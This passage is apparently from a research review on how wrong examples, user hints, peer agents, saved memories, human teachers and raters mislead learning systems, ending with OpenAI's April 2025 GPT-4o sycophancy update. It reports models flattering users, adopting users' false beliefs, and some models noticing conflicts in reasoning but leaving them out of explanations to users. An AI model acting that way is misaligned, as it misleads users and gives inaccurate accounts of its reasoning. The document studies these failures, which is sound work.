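A minority of random mistakes can be harmless if each label is a yes or no. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports that small, specially trained networks achieved perfect accuracy when a fifth of the labels in the prompt were flipped. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), similar networks had to fit a curve to 39 points, and random errors in 10 of them significantly harmed their performance. The results may differ because correct yes-or-no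 labels can outweigh wrong ones, while each misplaced point pulls the curve towards it.

### Worked examples and current models

Prompts for harder problems often include worked solutions. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested solutions with wrong reasoning or wrong final answers. Accuracy was about the same with four or five flawed solutions as with correct ones, but with 40 it fell by nearly half on some tasks.

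That may explain why some newer models seem immune to misleading examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that faulty worked examples rarely hurt Qwen2.5 models' performance on mathematics. The paper suggests that these models mostly ignore the examples, but it tested only four or eight at a time.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that even correct examples can lower accuracy on sentiment, logic and word problems. An example that only looks similar to the new problem can mislead reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that copied a step from an example because both problems used the digits 1 to 8, although the new problem needed a different method. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved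 from training problems cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5% in one setting, partly because the retrieved examples were much longer. Experiments on wrong examples therefore need to compare them with correct examples of similar length.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested current models on examples that consistently follow a false rule. Each of their 3,500 prompts presented a pseudoscientific claim and several examples that followed it, then asked a question whose true answer differed from the one the claim implied. The claim was never labeled false, but the prompts contained clues, such as a description of it as someone's personal theory. Models were scored on the share of true answers among those that matched either the truth or the false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%, Kimi K3 44.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%.

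Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy on ordinary in-context tasks rose from 44.9% for the smallest model tested to 72.3% for the largest, but the share of true answers fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Removing the examples raised the share of true answers by 29.8 points on average, while removing only the claim raised it by 7.5.

Some of these failures may occur because the model mistakes a false pattern for the task, since examples in a prompt normally show what the user wants. The researchers' remedy is consistent with this explanation. They trained models on a mix of prompts in which the demonstrated rule applied and similar prompts in which it didn't. After this training, the share of true answers rose by 9.2 points on average, and accuracy on ordinary in-context tasks rose by 5.8.

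### Wrong hints from users, documents and other agents

People often state their own opinion when they ask a question. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) followed each exercise with a wrong answer, presented as the user's view, and a reason for it. Every model became less accurate. Even DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which were among the best when no wrong answer was suggested, became highly vulnerable when the reason came from another model's real mistake.

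Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions where the user stated a false belief. With reasoning on, all three changed right answers to "uncertain" less often, but they changed "uncertain" to the user's wrong answer more often. Reasoning reduced direct switches from right to wrong in only some of the models. An instruction not to defer to the user raised one model's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points.

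One reason may be that a model's own reasoning can lead it to agree with the user. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looked for sentences in a model's reasoning whose removal made a correct answer more likely. It found that agreement with a wrong user built up gradually as the model reasoned, so the prompt alone had not determined the answer.

On all but one dataset in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models also usually adopted a document's answer when it contradicted their own knowledge. GPT and Claude models kept their own answers more often than the other models did. A model that pointed out the conflict to the user was much more likely to keep its answer, though greater certainty about that answer could explain both. Gemini and two open models often noticed the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

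Prompting a model to check a document can lead it to adopt the document's error. *FutureBench* (2026) describes a false passage that named Julian Castro as President Biden's nominee for health secretary. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra without the passage and under a baseline prompt, but switched to Castro under a prompt labelled "Verify". The researchers collected 31 such reversals on questions about more recent events. They chose these cases because the model had switched, so the cases don't show how often checking fails.

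Tests with other agents often follow a 1951 experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, a model sees seven other participants give the same wrong answer before it answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) first lets the model answer alone, then tells it that several other models agree on a different answer. Models that abandoned a right answer mostly switched to the group's answer.

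That experiment also measures how often a model accepts a correction after its own mistake. Methods that make a model resist wrong peers tend to make it less receptive to right ones. Which effect matters more depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, keeps 60% of its right answers when a unanimous group is wrong, and accepts 70% of the corrections when the group is right. If the group is right 80% of the time, independently of the model, the model loses 6.4 points of accuracy by listening to it (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4) and gains 11.2 (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7). If the group is right only 60% of the time, the model loses 12.8 points and gains 8.4.

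Real models may do worse than in this example. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer were more effective at misleading a model than peers who agreed on the right answer were at correcting it. Describing a peer as an authority made the model more likely to choose that peer's answer, right or wrong. The paper recommends having the model check each answer against the question instead of counting votes.

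Nearly all these tests record a single change of answer, but *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows a discussion over several rounds. In one case, four of seven agents began with the right answer, none of them very confident. By the third round, the group had agreed on a wrong answer, and one agent had gone from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% in the wrong one. This single case doesn't show how often more discussion makes a group worse.

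### Agents that save their own mistakes

Bad text has a lasting effect when an agent stores it in memory. After each task, many agents save the request and what they did, then retrieve the most similar attempts as examples for the next task. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new request closely resembles a saved one, the agent tends to produce a similar output, including any mistakes. If the agent saves that output too, the mistake can spread to later tasks.

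The experiments used three agents. One answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. All three mostly used GPT-4o-mini, and each worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent saves | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
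| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion of unhelpful attempts | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion of unhelpful attempts | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

The agents that saved every attempt stayed level or got worse as they worked, while those with the strict check kept improving. To isolate the effect of saved mistakes, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same past situations but with correct solutions in place of the agent's own. The performance gap between the two versions widened over time when the ordinary agent saved everything or relied on a language model's approval, but closed when it used the strict check.

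A simple calculation shows how saved mistakes can cause a plateau. Suppose an agent retrieves one past attempt at random, and fails 20% of the time after a good one and 80% of the time after a bad one. If b is the share of bad attempts in its memory, it fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6b. If the agent saves every attempt, b and the failure rate both settle at 50%. If a checker saves all the good attempts and only 30% of the bad ones, b settles at about 9% and the failure rate at about 26%.

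Deletion removed attempts that had often led to poor results when the agent retrieved them. It helped in all three tasks when the strict check judged those results, but it made two of the agents worse when a language model judged them, because the model sometimes discarded useful attempts. The strict check simulated a human reviewer by comparing each output with the known answer, which a deployed agent rarely has.

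### Lessons that go wrong as the agent rewrites them

Many agents save general lessons instead of whole attempts, and rewrite them as they gain experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this rewriting can hurt performance even when the experience is correct. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles without a memory. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after every puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only a little over half of the same puzzles. When it summarised all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The repeated rewriting had dropped details, such as the conditions under which a lesson applied.

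Zhang and colleagues also let agents with stronger models manage their own memories over 400 steps on similar puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved at first and then declined, so a short test would have shown only the improvement. Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its score without a memory.

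Deleting a faulty lesson may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which a wrong rule leads to a flawed attempt, and the agent later derives the same rule from that attempt. They propose saving only the attempts and their outcomes. The agent then writes guidance for a task when needed and discards it afterward.

The researchers compared discarding the guidance with saving it over ten rounds of memory updates. With the open model Llama-4-Scout, success on unseen household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. The evidence for the cycle is a correlation between old and new rules, so other faults in the saved guidance may account for part of the difference in success. Bad guidance can also still affect the agent after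 it is discarded, because the agent keeps the attempts it made under that guidance and can learn from them again.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing each lesson before the agent saves it. Improvement on the task that produced the lesson is not enough to justify saving it, because the lesson may be an unsafe shortcut or may apply less widely than it seems to. In the paper's experiments, agents that used this test performed better and saved fewer harmful lessons than agents with other kinds of memory.

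## Human teachers and deployed systems

In the task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, Bignold and colleagues had the simulated advisors make random mistakes at rates taken from a trial with people, *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. But some of the people's mistakes followed a pattern.

### Recommending a move and judging one

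The participants were 20 university students with no experience of machine learning. The researchers first explained the best strategy, which is to drive as high as possible up one side, turn round and repeat. Ten students then recommended left or right for the car's next move, and the car followed the recommendation. The other ten approved or disapproved of the car's last move, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. At each step they had half a second to press a key if they wanted to.

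| | Recommending | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that was right | 94.9% | 48.5% |
| Share of steps with advice | 47.3% | 26.9% |

The students' judgements were about as accurate as coin tosses. The students knew the strategy, so the researchers suspect that the problem was timing. A recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still right, because the best move rarely changes from one step to the next. But a late judgement applies to a later move than the one the student meant, and an untrained car's moves often change between steps.

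The wrong recommendations fit this explanation. They were most common in the middle of the valley, where the best move changes, so the errors were systematic. A car that stored them would have made mistakes in the same few places regardless of who taught it.

The rates are rough because each student taught for a single attempt and gave about nine pieces of advice on average, fewer than 200 in total. The difference in accuracy is too large to put down to chance, but the difference in how often the two groups gave advice is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.11). It counts as significant in the study because the threshold was set at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of the study's results. The study also didn't measure how well the cars learned.

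### Praise, boredom and frustration

The students' judgements were 66% positive overall, and every student gave at least 57% praise. The researchers treat any share above half as bias, although a car that usually moved well would deserve more praise than criticism. They also cite earlier studies in which people preferred rewarding a learner to punishing it.

If praise counts as reward, giving more praise than criticism can change the best policy. At these rates, the average judgement is worth 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving that on every step forever is worth 0.32/(1 − 0.9) = 3.2, so a learner would earn more by continuing to play than by reaching a goal worth 1. In the valley task, a penalty of 1 per step prevents this, but without one the learner could end up like the bicycle that rode in circles.

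People also tend to stop praising a learner that seems to have mastered the task, according to earlier work cited in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015). Suppose a move's estimated value of 1 came entirely from praise. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate drops to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 over the next three tries without praise. The learner may then abandon a correct move because the praise stopped. A method avoids this problem if it treats praise as evidence about which move is best, because the earlier praise still counts.

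Teachers' attention can also fade. *Human Engagement* cites trials in which people who were asked constant questions became bored and frustrated, and some lost track of what they were teaching. An advisor's accuracy at the start of a session may therefore not reliably predict their accuracy an hour later.

Ignoring some of the advice at random, one of the defences described earlier, can frustrate the people giving it. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) had people train two agents to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a simulated world. The first agent learned from praise and criticism by policy shaping, the approach behind Advise. The second followed spoken instructions immediately, kept following them for a while, and did so again whenever it returned to the same situation. Participants found the second agent less frustrating.

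Krening also found that people became more frustrated when the agent followed their advice only some of the time, because it seemed to disregard them. Frustrated people are likely to give up, which a simulated advisor never does. But an obedient agent repeats a wrong instruction until the teacher replaces it, and Krening accepts that the agent's final policy may be slightly worse than the best one.

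### What a teacher's silence means

Griffith and colleagues had tested Advise only with simulated teachers. Cederborg and colleagues tried it with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results could not come from some volunteers seeing easier situations. On average, the volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of moves.

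The researchers compared them with a program that knew one winning strategy and criticised every departure from it. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 games on two boards. The learner assumed that 70% of the labels were correct.

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
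| People told that silence meant approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence meant disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People taught better than the program did, perhaps because they accepted several ways of winning. A simulated advisor that seems flawless can give bad advice if it treats one good solution as the only one.

Learning was faster when the learner treated silence as approval, even if the teachers had been told that silence would mean disapproval. This may be due more to the videos than to what the teachers meant. The moves recorded in them were better than random, and labels that approved of every move worked better than labels that disapproved of every move.

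The scores measure learning speed, since all the learners eventually found the best policy on these boards. On the second board, performance levelled off or dipped for a while because some learners had learned to grab a food pellet in the centre early, which earned an immediate reward but sometimes left them trapped by the ghost. Some runs settled only after about 750 games, so a shorter experiment could have made the delay look like a permanent plateau.

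Advise treats every label as new evidence, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a move once is probably more likely to misjudge it again. With an assumed accuracy of 70%, one false criticism lowers Advise's estimate of the probability that a move is good from 50% to 30%, and three lower it to 7%, even if all three come from the same misunderstanding.

### Half an hour of coaching

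Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, let people coach a learner that had already practised following advice. The method has three steps:

1. The learner practises simple instructions, such as moving towards a given point, and earns a reward for obeying.
2. A coach guides it through a new and harder task.
3. A second policy copies the successful attempts, so that it can do the task without advice.

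In the tests with people, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, did the coaching by clicking on a screen for 30 minutes. A simulated four-legged robot learned to cross a maze about as well as one that had received 3,000 more pieces of feedback from a programmed reward. In a second task, unlocking a door, coaching worked slightly less well on average than recorded demonstrations. These results are only suggestive because the first task had two training runs per condition and the second had three.

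Copying only successful attempts removes advice that made an attempt fail, but not advice that led to the goal by a poor route. Watkins and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in a simpler maze by replacing some of a programmed coach's target points with neighbouring ones. High error rates significantly hurt performance. The researchers consider this test harsher than real coaching, since a person would probably notice the learner was stuck and correct the instruction.

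A learner could stop improving too early even when its coach made no mistakes. In two of the robot's mazes, ordinary reinforcement learning failed at first but was almost perfect after a million rewards, while the coached learner levelled off at a lower performance. Watkins and colleagues attribute such failures to learners not fully understanding the instructions. For example, a learner that is told "open the door" only when a door is in front of it may respond to the door and ignore the words.

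### How often raters agree

Reward models are trained on people's preferences. The accuracy of those people is hard to measure because there is usually no independent record of the right answer, so researchers measure agreement instead.

In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. Agreement was lower in *SocialArena* (2026), where three raters chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, only two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Two raters picked at random would agree about 57% of the time (0.39 + 0.53/3), compared with 25% by chance. The tasks and labels differ, so the figures don't show that agreement has fallen.

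People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

Suppose a rater has a fixed preference but reports the wrong one with probability e each time. The rater then gives the same answer twice with probability

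(1 − e)² + e²

which is 0.68 when e is 0.2. On this simple model, a rater resembles a verifier that reverses a fifth of its verdicts at random. For slight preferences, e is about 0.29. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences to test its models.

Raters' agreement can't be used to detect mistakes they share. If three raters each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But if all three wrongly believe that a confident tone is a sign of accuracy, they can agree perfectly on wrong ratings. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which might reflect better judgement or shared biases.

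*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research suggesting that two raters can disagree without either being wrong, because a question is ambiguous or their values differ, and that a majority vote can under-represent some groups. When raters disagree for these reasons, there may be no single true reward for the labels to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters' inconsistency varies by subject, so a single error rate for all their labels would be misleading.

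### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of human feedback making a widely used system worse is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

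In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller one that followed on 2 May (Willison, 2025).

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

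Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2, so the best policy changes even though neither signal has become less accurate.

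OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

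Outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals or a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, so even a full record of the release would not isolate the cause.

Slower learning is an unlikely explanation. The model had learned to please users too well, and more training on the same rewards would probably have strengthened the habit. The model was worse by OpenAI's own standards for its behaviour, but without a curve of true performance, nobody outside the company can tell whether performance levelled off or declined during training. The withdrawal also doesn't show whether better feedback could have repaired the model, because OpenAI replaced it with an earlier version.

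Sycophancy in deployed models continued after that update. In May 2026, Willison quoted figures from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The figures don't show whether human ratings or any other part of training caused this behaviour, so they are weaker evidence about misleading feedback than OpenAI's account.
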